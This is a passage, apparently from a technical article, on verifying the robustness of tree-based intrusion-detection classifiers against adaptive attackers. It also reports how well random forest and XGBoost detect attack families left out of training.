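For a fixed, deterministic model, a proof of stability covers such attackers. They can use the model's answers to choose which member of A(x) to submit, but no member changes the prediction. The proof still holds if they send test queries from outside A(x), as long as the final input lies within it. The same argument covers the attacker in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* who alters each packet while the connection is running, if the finished connection lies in A(x).

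But the attack set must cover everything the attacker can do over time. In the example tree, the attacker has rules r1 and r2 and a budget of 10. From (8,8), two uses of r1 lower x1 to 6, which doesn't change the label, and the tree is stable. If the attacker gets a new budget of 10 after a rejection and continues from (6,8), one more use of r1 changes the label. To cover m such attempts, the user can verify the tree with m times the budget.

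The argument fails if the model changes between attempts. If the owner retrains the model on submitted transactions, the attacker can poison it. A system that chooses at random among several models needs a proof for each one, because an attacker who keeps trying will eventually meet the weakest. Verifiers can provide these proofs, but the user has to know that the system chooses among models at random.

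### Attacks of a new kind

An attacker who invents a new kind of attack, like the spammer who can choose among many messages, may not start from an input that the user has verified. Zaro measured how much this matters by removing one family of attacks from the training data, retraining the models, and testing them on the missing family.

| Attack connections | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
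| Known families, altered with a limit of up to 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Unseen families, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% |
| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Unseen distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The first row gives the lowest detection rate under the attacks that Zaro ran, without the MILP. The two models are equally robust by this measure, but the random forest detects almost twice as many unseen attacks. The random forest's detection rate for port scans also depended heavily on the sample of training data. It was above 80% in two runs and below 26% in the other three. On a second dataset, the average detection rates for unseen families were higher, at 83.3% for the random forest and 71.0% for XGBoost.

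A faster or more expressive verifier wouldn't close this gap, because the user would still have to describe the new attack before the verifier could check it. A rule for the whole input space, such as one that requires an alarm for every connection above a certain rate, can cover some unseen attacks, but someone must still know in advance that all such connections are harmful.
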